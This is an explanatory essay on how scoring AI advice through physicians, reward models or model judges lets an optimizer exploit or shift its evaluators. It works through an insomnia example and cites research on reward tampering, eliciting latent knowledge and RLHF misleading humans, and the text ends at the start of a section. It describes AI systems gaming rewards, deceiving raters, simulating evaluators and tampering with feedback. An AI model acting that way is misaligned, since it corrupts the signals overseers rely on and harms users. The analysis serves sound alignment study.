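# How Human Raters Make Objective AI Targets Open to Manipulation

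## What an objective standard of benefit is and how it becomes a training signal

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want, or as the systems ought to act. The developer of a system has to pick a target for it. If the system advises people, the developer can aim at what the user wants, approves of or enjoys hearing, or at what is good for the user, whatever the user thinks of it. The second target is roughly what people expect of a doctor.

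A language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) learns from scores, but no instrument measures how much good a reply did. Developers therefore ask people to judge the replies, or use other models that imitate those people. A system trained this way might do well by influencing the judges, even though aiming at a person's good sounds safer, partly because it seems to give the system no reason to influence what its users want. Some would say that the system's target still depends on attitudes, the judge's rather than the user's.

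### What can be good for a person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the term for what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else, and sorts theories of it into three standard groups. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this view by imagining a machine that could give someone the experience of writing a great novel without writing one. If a woman enjoys this as much as the real thing, a hedonist has to count her as equally well off. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If the woman wants to write a novel, and not just to feel as though she had, the machine leaves her desire unfulfilled. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people independently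 of pleasure and desire, so a contented recluse who doesn't want friends is still missing something.

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, calls a theory subjective if it makes how good a life is depend on the person's attitudes toward what she gets, and objective if it holds that at least some things are good or bad for her without essentially involving any such attitude. The desire theory is the clearest example of a subjective theory, and the objective list theory is the clearest example of an objective one. Hedonism is harder to classify. Heathwood counts only some forms of it as subjective, and the classification depends largely on whether pleasure is a distinctive feeling or any experience that the person wants to be having.

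For AI, it is useful to define an objective standard of benefit a little more broadly than any one theory does. Under such a standard, something can be good for a person whether or not that person wants or approves of it. An attitude-based target has a score that depends on what some person wants, believes or approves of, so we can always ask whose attitudes these are.

An objective list also needs some basis for deciding what goes on it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth family of theories, perfectionism, on which a good life consists in exercising characteristic human capacities well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead treats perfectionism as one explanation of why things belong on the list. Either way, it says, people decide what goes on the list by reflective judgment, or intuition, and hedonists and desire theorists have nothing better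 to go on. It also discusses the objection that such lists are élitist because they declare things good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One reply is to put autonomy on the list, and another is that a theory of what is good for someone gives nobody permission to impose it.

### Six things an AI system could align with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) sets out six possible targets, mostly for the simple case of one person and one AI agent. The problems with each target lead him to the next.

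| Target | The agent does | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | Literal compliance: King Midas got exactly the gold he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means | People form misinformed, irrational or harmful intentions |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour shows the user to prefer | People choose things that harm them, and people in deprivation learn to want less |
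| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | Full information is compatible with self-destructive aims |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for the user | Something can be in my interest, such as stealing, without my being entitled to it |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Which values, and who has the right to choose them |

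The objective standard of benefit is the fifth row. The four rows above it depend on the user's attitudes, whether stated, inferred from behaviour or hypothetical. An example from Heathwood shows how these attitudes can differ from well-being. A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. His request, intention and behaviour all favour the pie. His informed preference probably doesn't, though he might still want the pie if he knew about the allergy. Eating it would endanger his health whether or not he would still want it.

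Gabriel sees several advantages in the well-being target. He thinks people disagree fairly little about what makes a life go well, as most would list things such as physical health, education, autonomy and social relationships. An agent with this target also would not help people to harm themselves. He grants that science cannot observe a person's interests directly, and that researchers can instead collect data on what people believe contributes to their well-being and on what makes lives go well. He ultimately prefers to work from moral principles (the last row). When discussing that approach, he remarks that in practice an AI system would have to align with beliefs about value, not with value itself. He doesn't press this point against the well-being target, though it seems to apply there too.

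The safety appeal of targeting well-being is clearest when compared with a system that serves wants. In a case that Heathwood retells, Derek Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an overpowering desire for another dose, and he will always supply one. If well-being is simply a sum of fulfilled desires, you ought to accept. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar bargain with a machine in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily, but its training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. The assistant's best strategy is therefore to ignore her original request and support the fast food, which does leave her satisfied.

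An objective standard removes the direct reward for changing what users want. An assistant gains nothing by getting Alice to stop worrying about a harmful diet, because the diet harms her just as much as before. But an assistant that aims at Alice's health could still gain by getting her to like vegetables, since she would then eat more of them.

### From a standard to a score

Suppose an assistant advises someone who has slept badly for months, and the standard is restored sleep and health. The person would like to hear that it is fine to go to bed early and nap in the afternoon. A common treatment for chronic insomnia involves nearly the opposite, a fixed rising time and fewer hours in bed, and it tends to make people more tired before it helps. The advice the person prefers at the end of the chat can easily differ from the advice that would improve their sleep two months later.

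Training rarely scores an outcome such as sleep directly, though that would be the natural choice. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who want AI providers to offer an optional mode that serves long-term well-being, explain why in *Position*. The outcomes that matter for well-being arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers substitute signals that are plentiful and immediate. Credit is also hard to assign. If the person sleeps better in December, it is unclear which of the forty messages in October should be rewarded. Anderson and colleagues still hope to measure delayed outcomes, including progress toward goals and reduced regret, although regret is also an attitude of the user's, formed later.

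What the developer can get quickly is an expert opinion. In the insomnia case a physician reads the transcript and rates it, and the standard reaches the assistant in steps:

1. Someone writes the standard down: the assistant should help the person recover sleep and health.
2. Someone turns it into a guideline or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The insomnia rubric might give two points for asking about snoring and current medication, three for recommending a fixed rising time, and take off ten for suggesting alcohol. (HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical test conversations, works with physician-written rubrics of this sort.)
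3. A rater, here the physician, reads the transcript with the guideline in hand and gives a verdict, say seven out of ten.
4. A model takes over from the physician. It can be a reward model, which learns from many such verdicts to predict the next one, or a model judge, a general-purpose language model that marks the transcript against the rubric.
5. The policy, which is the model in training and in this case the assistant itself, changes in whatever direction raises its score.

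Operationalization means turning a standard into a procedure that yields a score. An evaluator is any person or model whose verdict serves as that score, such as the physician, the reward model or the model judge.

The best-known way of running the last three steps is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two or more candidate responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train the reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. In the usual version, a larger difference between two responses' scores means a higher predicted probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one. The policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them without further input from the raters, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This process can cover far more responses than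 any group of people could read.

The training method does not determine what criterion raters use when they choose. Laukkonen and colleagues describe preference-based methods as not technically tied to any particular value system, and note that users may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to real understanding. A developer who wants an objective target can therefore keep the same algorithm and change the raters and their instructions. For example, physicians could replace ordinary users and be asked "which reply will do more for this person's sleep?" instead of "which reply do you like better?" This would probably be a large improvement in the insomnia case, but the data would still be a record of which reply somebody preferred.

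### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) names the quantities at different points of the chain. Each is a function that takes a request and a response and returns a number.

- R*, the oracle reward, is what the developer truly wants, for instance that an answer is correct.
- R_human is what raters say in practice, usually individuals working against the clock. They skim, miss subtle errors and tend to approve of responses that are assertive, long or flattering.
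- R_train is the cheap automatic stand-in for R_human, typically a reward model, and it is the only one of the three that training optimizes.

Their programming task shows how much these can differ even where correctness is fairly clear. R* was whether a program passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average. R_human was the verdict of a student who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. A pilot study found that these evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so for R_train the researchers used only the two easiest tests in the set. R_train correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one human's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. R_train was a good model of the evaluators and therefore tended to miss the same errors they did.

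In the insomnia case, R* is whether the person sleeps and recovers, R_human is the physician's rating, and R_train is the reward model's estimate of that rating. This use of R* differs from that of Wen and colleagues, who observe that R* typically comes from experts without time limits, often several of them together. In their reading-comprehension task, three to five such experts supplied the right answers. For the insomnia patient, R* has to mean the recovery. A panel of unhurried sleep specialists would be a better R_human, but the patient might still not recover after following advice they all considered sound.

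### The chain in the Flourishing AI Benchmark

In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) built a test that turns a theory of the good life into a number. Its standard has seven dimensions: physical and mental health, happiness, good character, a sense of purpose, close relationships, financial stability and faith.

Most of the list comes from Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, who looked for things that nearly everyone desires and that people seek for their own sake. Financial stability is included because it supports the rest. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a component of it, but Hilliard and colleagues made faith a separate dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. The list is not wholly objective in the sense above, since several definitions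 depend on the person's attitudes. For example, good relationships are defined partly as being as satisfying as the person would want.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. By the paper's breakdown, about 69 percent have a fixed correct answer, many of them taken from existing exams, and the rest ask for open-ended advice, as in "What should I do?" To mark the open-ended answers, Hilliard and colleagues give language models the persona of an expert in the relevant dimension, such as a financial professional for money questions. The model judge scores each answer on 25 weighted yes-or-no items. Negative totals become zero, and the rest are multiplied by 100/32.5, where 32.5 is the paper's figure for the highest possible total.

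Suppose the health judge gives a reply to the insomnia question 4 points for agreeing with at least half the principles of health, 3 for mentioning one of them, 1 for considering long-term effects, 1 for protecting the person's health and 0.25 for being actionable. The total is 9.25 points, which gives a score of 28. If the judge also gave the reply 0.25 for being persuasive and 2 for being more compassionate than a trained professional would be, the score would rise to 35 with the medical advice unchanged. If the judge found that the reply promotes harmful behaviour, the reply would lose 100 points and its score would fall to zero.

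Judges for the other dimensions also score any free answer they find relevant to their own. Each dimension then has up to three component scores: one for its fixed questions, one for its free questions and one for relevant answers to other dimensions' free questions. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which a weak component lowers more than it would an ordinary average. On faith, OpenAI's o3 had component scores of 74, 43 and 25, which combine to 43, compared with an ordinary average of 47. A second geometric mean, across the seven dimensions, gave o3 an overall score of 72, the highest of the 28 models in that first round. No model reached 90, the researchers' threshold for strong alignment, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

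In the terms of the insomnia example, the benchmark's R* is a flourishing life, but nobody measured it. Hilliard and colleagues say that finding out whether people flourish on a model's advice would take a long-term study. The benchmark also has no R_human for the free answers, because the model judge applies the rubric directly. Hilliard and colleagues leave a comparison with human experts to future work and rely for now on earlier findings that model judges can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. The benchmark produces a score but does not train a policy. Hilliard and colleagues would like developers to include well-being objectives in training too, and the simplest way to do that with this benchmark would be to use the judge's 0-to-100 score as the reward.

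## The argument that evaluation makes objective standards attitude-based

Suppose the physician rates a reply to the insomnia patient seven out of ten. She might have given it five if she had trained differently or had a longer day, and the patient would have slept the same. A system trained on her scores therefore learns partly about how she judges replies, as well as about sleep. The argument that an objective target becomes attitude-based during training starts from this influence of the rater.

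1. The standard does not mention anyone's attitudes. It asks for restored sleep and health.
2. The optimizer, meaning the procedure that adjusts the policy, receives only verdicts on the policy's replies. It never receives the benefit.
3. A verdict expresses what an evaluator believes about a reply and whether she approves of it.
4. Training therefore reinforces whatever raises the verdict, whether or not the user benefits.
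5. So the policy's effective target depends on the evaluator's attitudes.

The conclusion applies only to the effective target, meaning what the training makes more likely. The standard itself doesn't change, since sleep and health are still good for the patient whatever the physician thinks. The conclusion also doesn't require the policy to want high scores. Training strengthens whatever tendencies produced the high-scoring replies, and the policy might learn only a habit of recommending fixed wake-up times.

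Anyone who accepts premises 2 and 3 has more or less accepted the conclusion, given what "attitude-based" means. Premise 3 is false of some procedures, such as blood tests, which involve no approval. Premise 2 is usually true when developers train a system to give advice, because the benefit of the advice arrives too late to be used in training.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize something close to premise 2 in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They draw a graph whose arrows show what influences what, including what influences the reward. In their example, an AI reads a weather station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine is a latent variable for the developers, meaning they cannot observe it directly, although it affects things they do observe. The developers cannot check the AI's answers about sunshine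 against the truth, so the graph has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The patient's recovery is latent in the same way for a physician who reads the transcript on the day of the chat. Her verdict depends on the transcript and on what she believes about it.

### Attitudes that make things good and attitudes that are evidence

On a desire theory, if the would-be novelist stops wanting to write a novel, writing one stops being good for her. This dependence on attitudes is constitutive, because her wanting it was part of what made it good. Dependence on an expert's judgment is evidential instead. When the physician approves of a fixed rising time, her approval is evidence that it will help, and that evidence can mislead.

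If everything else is held fixed, a change in the user's desires may make the advice better for the user, according to a desire theorist, whereas a change in the physician's opinion leaves the advice exactly as good or bad as it was. But the score still rises when the physician becomes more favourable, just as a satisfaction score rises when the user does. The optimizer works from the score alone, so this philosophical difference has no effect on what it reinforces.

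That would matter little if the evidence stayed good. Gabriel says that in practice an AI would align with beliefs about value, "not with value itself", and he gives reasons to accept this. One is that values may exist and people's beliefs may reliably track them. Another is that even if no such values exist, aligning AI with a community's moral beliefs could be prudent, because shared ideals help communities solve collective-action problems and would often rule out malicious goals. For insomnia, the first reason is the relevant one. A physician's beliefs probably do track what helps people sleep, at least for the sort of advice she is used to reading. It is less clear that they would do so for replies that an optimizer has selected for her approval.

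An evaluator's verdict on a reply can be written as V = B + E, where B is the reply's benefit to the patient and E is the evaluator's error. Suppose that across ordinary replies B and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. A developer who samples sixteen replies and keeps the one with the highest verdict can expect a verdict of about 2.5, half of it benefit and half error. If the developer keeps the best of a thousand, the expected verdict is about 4.6, again half and half. The patient still gains from the harder selection, but the verdict overstates her gain by more. The benefit of real advice is also limited. If no reply can be worth more than 2 points to her, a policy that has reached that level can raise the verdict further only by increasing E.

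Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, who both work on alignment, discuss how much harm biased ratings do in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth agrees that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. He worries about ratings that are far from what people want in many situations, including some that an AI would reach only after training. He thinks the discrepancies are already large in ordinary life. For example, queues might take up 95 percent of his time at a theme park but about 30 percent of his memory of it.

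Tyre isn't fully convinced that the trouble lies in unfamiliar situations. At twenty he decided to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and he drifted toward lighter books because the measure ignored difficulty. Such books are ordinary, so his example seems to make the problem more general, requiring only an easy way to raise the score. For the insomnia assistant, this might be a confident tone or a reference to a clinical guideline. The physician's approval was good evidence when few replies had these features for their own sake, but it becomes worse evidence as training makes such replies more common.

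### A thermometer does not make temperature subjective

Temperature does not depend on the thermometers people use to measure it. A critic can say that, similarly, what physicians judge exists independently of their verdicts. This is correct about temperature and sleep, and it is compatible with the argument.

A target can depend on what somebody believes even when the property it is meant to track is objective. Suppose a developer rewards a heating system for the reading on a living-room thermometer. The system could raise the reading by warming the room or by warming the thermometer, but neither method depends on anyone's beliefs. If the developer instead rewards the system for how warm a resident says the room is, telling her that the heating has just come on might be enough to raise her estimate.

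The weather AI of Friedl and colleagues works the same way. The station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and always shows "no wind", and the AI learns of this. If the developers check its answers against a different station, the best policy is to stop repeating the report and estimate the wind from the other measurements. If they reward it for stating what the report contains, the best answer is "no wind", even in a gale. The wind is equally objective in both cases, but the answer that earns the reward depends on the instrument.

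An evaluator is an instrument in this sense. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats a person who visits a site and writes up what she finds as an important kind of sensor. The worst case it considers is an AI that incapacitates her and writes her report itself. The insomnia assistant could influence its evaluation by much milder means, since the physician only has to believe that the advice is sound.

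### Every target needs a measurement

Another critic might say that the argument proves too much. No developer can train a system toward a goal without measuring that goal somehow. A developer who aims at user satisfaction has to rely on ratings or clicks, and one who aims at profit has to rely on accounts. If needing to be measured makes a target non-objective, then no target is objective, and we seem to have learned nothing about well-being in particular.

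This argument is partly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states a very general version of the problem in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that no reward signal reliably shows whether a system did what people wanted, because a system can also get a high signal by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who produce it. He adds that nobody knows a rule for judging webcam images that only safe worlds would pass. Aiming at what users want therefore also leaves a gap between the goal and its measurement, so the gap is no reason to prefer that aim to objective standards.

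But not every measurement depends on someone's attitude. A kitchen scale can be wrong, but its errors don't come from beliefs about what it is weighing. An objective standard keeps most of its safety appeal if the developer can measure the benefit with such an instrument. That appeal doesn't survive in the same form if the developer measures the benefit by asking someone, because a person's beliefs then affect the reward again.

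It also matters that a language model's output is text. People routinely use text to change one another's minds, but it can't change the reading of a kitchen scale. An optimizer that searches for texts with high verdicts is searching among texts that can inform, reassure or mislead the physician.

### Experts are further away than users

A user may talk to an assistant every day for a year and tell it things she tells nobody else. A physician who rates transcripts has no such relationship with the assistant, doesn't depend on it, and doesn't hope to hear that fast food is fine. It seems much easier for an assistant to change the user's attitudes than the physician's. A developer who switches the target from the user's attitudes to the physician's has therefore made progress, even if the target is still attitude-based.

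This objection has considerable merit. Christiano and colleagues rely on a more complete distance when they discuss how to judge an AI's long-term plans. Because it might be easier for an AI to make future people happy with an outcome than to bring about a good one, they suggest that the person who evaluates a possible future should not live in it. The AI then cannot improve the evaluation by manipulating the people in that future into being easily satisfied. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge serious complications, including that the evaluator's preferences may differ from those of everyone in that future. A distant physician raises the same issue on a smaller scale, since she might care more about daytime alertness than this patient does.

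Whether distance protects a verdict depends on what could go wrong with it. A policy might shift the evaluator, changing her so that she would later judge the same output differently. For example, a series of transcripts might gradually persuade the physician that early bedtimes are harmless. Or the policy might exploit her by producing outputs that she rates above their true worth, while her dispositions stay the same. Researchers have formal models of when an optimizer has an incentive to do such things. Distance makes shifting harder because the physician reads few transcripts from any one system and talks to other people about medicine in between.

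It gives much less protection against exploitation. The optimizer doesn't need to interact with her, because her verdicts already contain information about her. Suppose she has rated 50,000 replies and tended to give half a point more to those citing a guideline, even where the guideline didn't apply. Training can exploit that tendency without anyone having planned it. Tyre describes how this can get worse over time. Raters miss some misleading replies, and training reinforces those while discouraging the ones raters catch. He considers having people rate a fixed collection of outcomes in advance, so that no system can adapt to them while they work. But he notes that the developer would use these ratings to train a reward model, and the new system would learn to game that model instead.

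Distance also has a drawback. An evaluator kept out of the conversation often can't see the outcome either, so she relies more on how the advice sounds. For example, a physician reading the transcript doesn't know how the user slept last night, as the user does. How far experts can be swayed is an empirical question, and the answer may differ a lot between professions.

### A model may learn the truth behind the verdicts

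The remaining objection is about learning rather than measurement. Pupils sometimes come to understand a subject better than the teacher who marked their work. Similarly, the simplest way for a model to account for many thousands of verdicts on medical advice might be to learn some medicine. If it did, the verdicts would have guided it towards the truth, and the resulting target could be more objective than the raters.

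Christiano and colleagues examine this possibility with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery, and people watch the room through a camera. A model called the predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the system carries out sequences whose video looks good. Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If so, the predictor must contain some information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video so well.

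The natural remedy is to train another component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developers can train it only on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would do well on these scenes.

- A direct translator uses the predictor's own information about what is going on in the vault and puts it into human terms. It answers with what people ought to believe.
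- A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator give identical answers on simple scenes. When a theft is too sophisticated for people to follow, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

If people made no mistakes labeling the training scenes, both reporters have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so the labels alone give no reason to expect one over the other. If people did make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces them and the translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues note that simulating a human is in a sense the right way to produce the labels, since a human produced them.

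In the insomnia case, the two reporters correspond to two reward models. One has learned which advice helps people sleep, and the other has learned what this physician will say. They agree on every transcript she judges correctly. When she is wrong, the second model predicts her verdict better, which is what RLHF trains a reward model to do.

Yudkowsky adds that human raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best explanation of their answers will therefore include these errors, and a system that faithfully learns human feedback will learn them too. He gives no data for this in his list, but it fits the habits of hurried raters that Wen and colleagues describe, such as approving of long answers. A learner could represent such a habit quite simply.

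The regularity matters because random mistakes do much less harm. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves while in use, draws on a 2013 result by Natarajan and colleagues that label errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged, even at substantial rates. Errors that fall on the cases a model already gets wrong, however, reinforce its mistakes as training continues. If the physician hit the wrong key on one transcript in ten, collecting more transcripts would largely cancel out the errors, but if she always overrates replies that cite a guideline, a model trained on more of her ratings learns that bias more accurately.

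Experimental evidence also supports the objector. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained a strong language model only on the predictions of a weaker one. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. This is surprising if one expects models to become simulators of whoever labels their data, because the strong model was trained to match the weak one's labels, including the mistakes.

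Researchers disagree about why this happens, but several explanations involve the strong model not fully learning its supervisor's errors. The strong model may have a greater capacity to represent the problem, its training may penalize complicated solutions more heavily, or the researchers may have stopped training before it fully learned those errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a 2024 theory in which the strong model does better when it cannot fit the weak model's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which derives bounds on the strong model's errors, warns that training it too long will make it overfit to the weak supervision.

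On these accounts, a model outperforms its supervisor partly because it fails to learn the supervisor's errors. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore the crux. A model may well miss a physician's errors and learn the underlying medicine if the errors are irregular, but if they are regular, a capable model with enough training should be able to learn both the medicine and the errors, and it will score better for doing so. Weak-to-strong experiments in which one model supervises another don't show whether physicians' errors are regular.

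Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful than Yudkowsky about mistaken labels. A developer could penalize an answer only where a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, or could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. The developer could also find the few examples with an unusual influence on the reporter and relabel them more carefully. And if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. That rate would be hard to achieve for questions about a vault and looks out of reach for medical advice, where careful experts often have no settled answer.

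They consider it a deeper problem that even perfect labels would not distinguish the translator from the simulator. Attempts to favor the translator have tended to meet counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposed solutions, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The idea is that a simulator ignores most of that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations compatible with the video, so its answers would vary too.

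Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The agent might instead simulate the evaluation, and its behaviour during training need not reveal this. The result doesn't show that such simulators are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internals. The paper also identifies conditions under which correct feedback does give an agent an incentive to answer honestly.

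One method tries to use what a model has learned about evaluators. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find truth-related information in the models' internal activity with unsupervised methods. It proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, then asking it at deployment to act as an ideal evaluator would want. This could work if the differences between poor and good oversight point toward the truth. But the ideal evaluator is still extrapolated from real ones, and comparing real evaluators would not reveal mistakes they all share.

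Even a model that knows the truth might not act on it. Wentworth expects a capable AI to have a roughly human concept of happiness, because the concept is useful for understanding people. But he doubts that training on ratings would make this concept the AI's goal, because pursuing ratings earns more reward wherever happiness and high ratings differ during training. Tyre replies that a system has no detailed picture of the rating process early on, so it might first learn simpler rules, such as not hurting people, and some of these could last. Neither cites an experiment that would settle this. On current evidence, a model that learns from verdicts may learn the truth they track, but predicting verdicts well is weak evidence that it has.

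### Degrees of dependence

None of these objections defeats the argument, but together they make "attitude-based" look more like a scale than a category. Procedures differ in how much of the score someone's beliefs determine, and in whether those beliefs enter before or after the policy produces its output. The table starts with the procedure that depends least on belief.

| Procedure | Where belief enters | How the score could rise without the benefit |
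|---|---|---|
| Measured sleep, from a recording of brain activity | Someone chose what to record and when. After that, fixed criteria turn the recording into hours of sleep | A sedative lengthens sleep and harms health |
| Unit test, an automatic check of a piece of software | A programmer decided beforehand what the software should do in each case | The software handles the tested cases and fails on others |
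| Physician reading a transcript | Her beliefs about medicine and about this patient shape every verdict | The advice sounds better to her than it is |
| Model of that physician | Her earlier beliefs, as the model has reconstructed them from her verdicts | The advice appeals to her known habits, or to a quirk of the model that she doesn't share |

A sleep recording depends mostly on the sleep itself. Someone has to judge that hours of sleep are a fair measure of recovery, but the assistant's reply comes too late to influence that judgment. A unit test depends more on opinion, because the expected result of each test is a programmer's view of what counts as correct. However, the program's persuasiveness doesn't affect whether it passes. Unit tests also vary, and a program can pass a couple of simple ones, like those Wen and colleagues used in training, far more easily than a full set.

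The physician forms her belief after the policy produces its output. This is a large change, because the policy's own words can now influence her verdict. Unlike a unit test, she can also notice things that no one anticipated.

The model of the physician belongs at the bottom of the table, though its place is less obvious. Its scores indirectly represent her beliefs, and benefit can influence them only insofar as it influenced her. It is more like the unit test in that it can't be persuaded and will give the same reply the same score until someone retrains it. But it has inherited her systematic errors and has some of its own, and a policy can try millions of replies on it.

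A procedure that depends less on belief isn't always better. An assistant rewarded for hours of recorded sleep might learn to recommend sedatives to everyone, and a physician would immediately recognize the problem. A developer could therefore reasonably have the physician assign the score, but would then have to worry about what the assistant can get her to believe.

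## Formal models of an optimizer that can influence its evaluators

An assistant can exploit how the physician already judges replies, or change how she judges them. It can also control what she sees. If it steers the patient away from mentioning that last week's plan failed, she honestly judges a transcript that misleads her by leaving out the failure.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) similarly distinguish reward gaming, where an agent exploits mistakes in the reward's definition, from reward tampering, where it changes the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with the feedback that trains the reward function, the information that the function receives (for example, by gluing a picture in front of a camera), or the function itself (for example, by rewriting the program that computes it).

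Whether the developer keeps collecting ratings largely determines which of these earns reward. In the simplest form of RLHF, the physician rates a single batch of replies, and the reward model then stays frozen while the policy trains. In online reward modeling, the developer keeps showing her the policy's latest replies and updates the reward model with her ratings.

| The policy's method | Frozen reward model | Repeated rounds of feedback |
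|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the physician | Works, because the reward model has learned her habits | Works until she notices and marks such replies down |
| Shifting the physician | Earns nothing, because her later verdicts don't affect the score | Can work, because her changed verdicts train the next reward model |
| Controlling what the evaluator sees | Works, because the reward model scores only the text it receives | Works, and also affects what the next reward model learns |

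### Exploiting a physician who never changes

Suppose the assistant can give the insomnia patient one of two responses. Response A recommends a fixed rising time and warns that the first weeks will be tiring. On a scale from 0 to 1, its true benefit is 0.8 and the physician's approval of it is 0.7. Response B offers a milder plan with a lot of reassurance. Its true benefit is 0.5 and the physician's approval of it is 0.9. The optimizer maximizes approval, so it picks B, which raises approval by 0.2 and lowers the patient's benefit by 0.3.

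This result needs few assumptions. There is only one round, so the optimizer's horizon (how far ahead it counts rewards) doesn't matter, and the physician never has to encounter the assistant again. The optimizer only has to be able to find B. A reward model that has learned these two approval values will keep scoring B higher for as long as the developer uses it.

Everitt and Hutter regard online reward modeling as a promising way to deal with reward gaming, because the user can penalize each trick as the agent discovers it. If the physician follows up with her patients, finds that those who received B are still sleeping badly, and lowers her approval of B to 0.5, the next reward model will favour A. But her verdicts now affect how much reward the policy can get in later rounds, so the policy can benefit from influencing her judgment.

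### Feedback tampering

Everitt and Hutter represent the problem with a causal influence diagram, a graph of arrows like the one for the weather station. Square nodes stand for the agent's actions, round nodes for events and diamonds for rewards. In the diagram for online reward modeling, an arrow runs from each action to the state of the world that follows it, and another runs from that state to the reward. A longer path also connects the state to the reward, passing first through the user's feedback and then through the current estimate of what the user wants.

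The insomnia assistant would take the short route by writing replies that score well by the current estimate of the physician's standard. It would take the longer route by changing the feedback she gives, which would change the standard the reward model applies to later replies.

An agent can affect only what lies downstream of its actions, and has a reason to affect only what lies upstream of its reward. The physician's feedback is downstream of the agent's actions and upstream of its reward. If every route from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can benefit from the variable only as a source of information. Her feedback has a route to the reward that bypasses those actions, so the agent could gain by controlling it. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a standard reward-modeling agent may have a feedback tampering incentive. The incentive isn't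 certain, because the diagram doesn't show how much reward either route yields, and a reward model that ignored feedback would create no such incentive.

Their toy example has an agent that moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The user is equally likely to want or not want each kind of object, and the agent can find out which by visiting an expert. It can also visit a fool, who is happy with anything. The reward model treats feedback from whichever one the agent visits as accurate. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, each worth 1 if the user wants it and −1 if not. An agent that asks the expert and moves only what the user wants gets an expected reward of 1. An agent that asks the fool moves both objects and gets a reward of 2, although the user's expected benefit is zero.

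Neither the expert nor the fool changes their mind, so the agent gains only by choosing whose opinion to learn from. In some of Everitt and Hutter's other examples, the agent does change people. In one, a robot asks its user a leading question, promising a luxurious afterlife to people who ask for rocks, because rocks are easier to collect. In another, which they label as possibly real, a social network gradually erodes a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes the site's content.

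The incentive also depends on how the agent plans. Everitt and Hutter consider agents that evaluate their plans by the current reward estimate, not the one that later feedback will produce. If such an agent anticipates that new feedback will change its later actions, it has a reason to avoid all feedback, and it runs from both the expert and the fool if they chase it. If it instead plans as though its later actions would follow the current estimate, it has no incentive to tamper with feedback. It could still meet the fool by accident, and if the fool's feedback led it to keep returning, a single visit could permanently ruin its estimate. Everitt and Hutter want feedback that doesn't depend on where the agent is, an idea that *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops into a training method.

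### Changing the reward model without changing the physician

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how feedback can go wrong even if the rater's standards stay the same and the model doesn't plan anything. This can happen in RLHF because comparisons record which reply a rater preferred but not why, and because the model in training writes the replies that raters compare.

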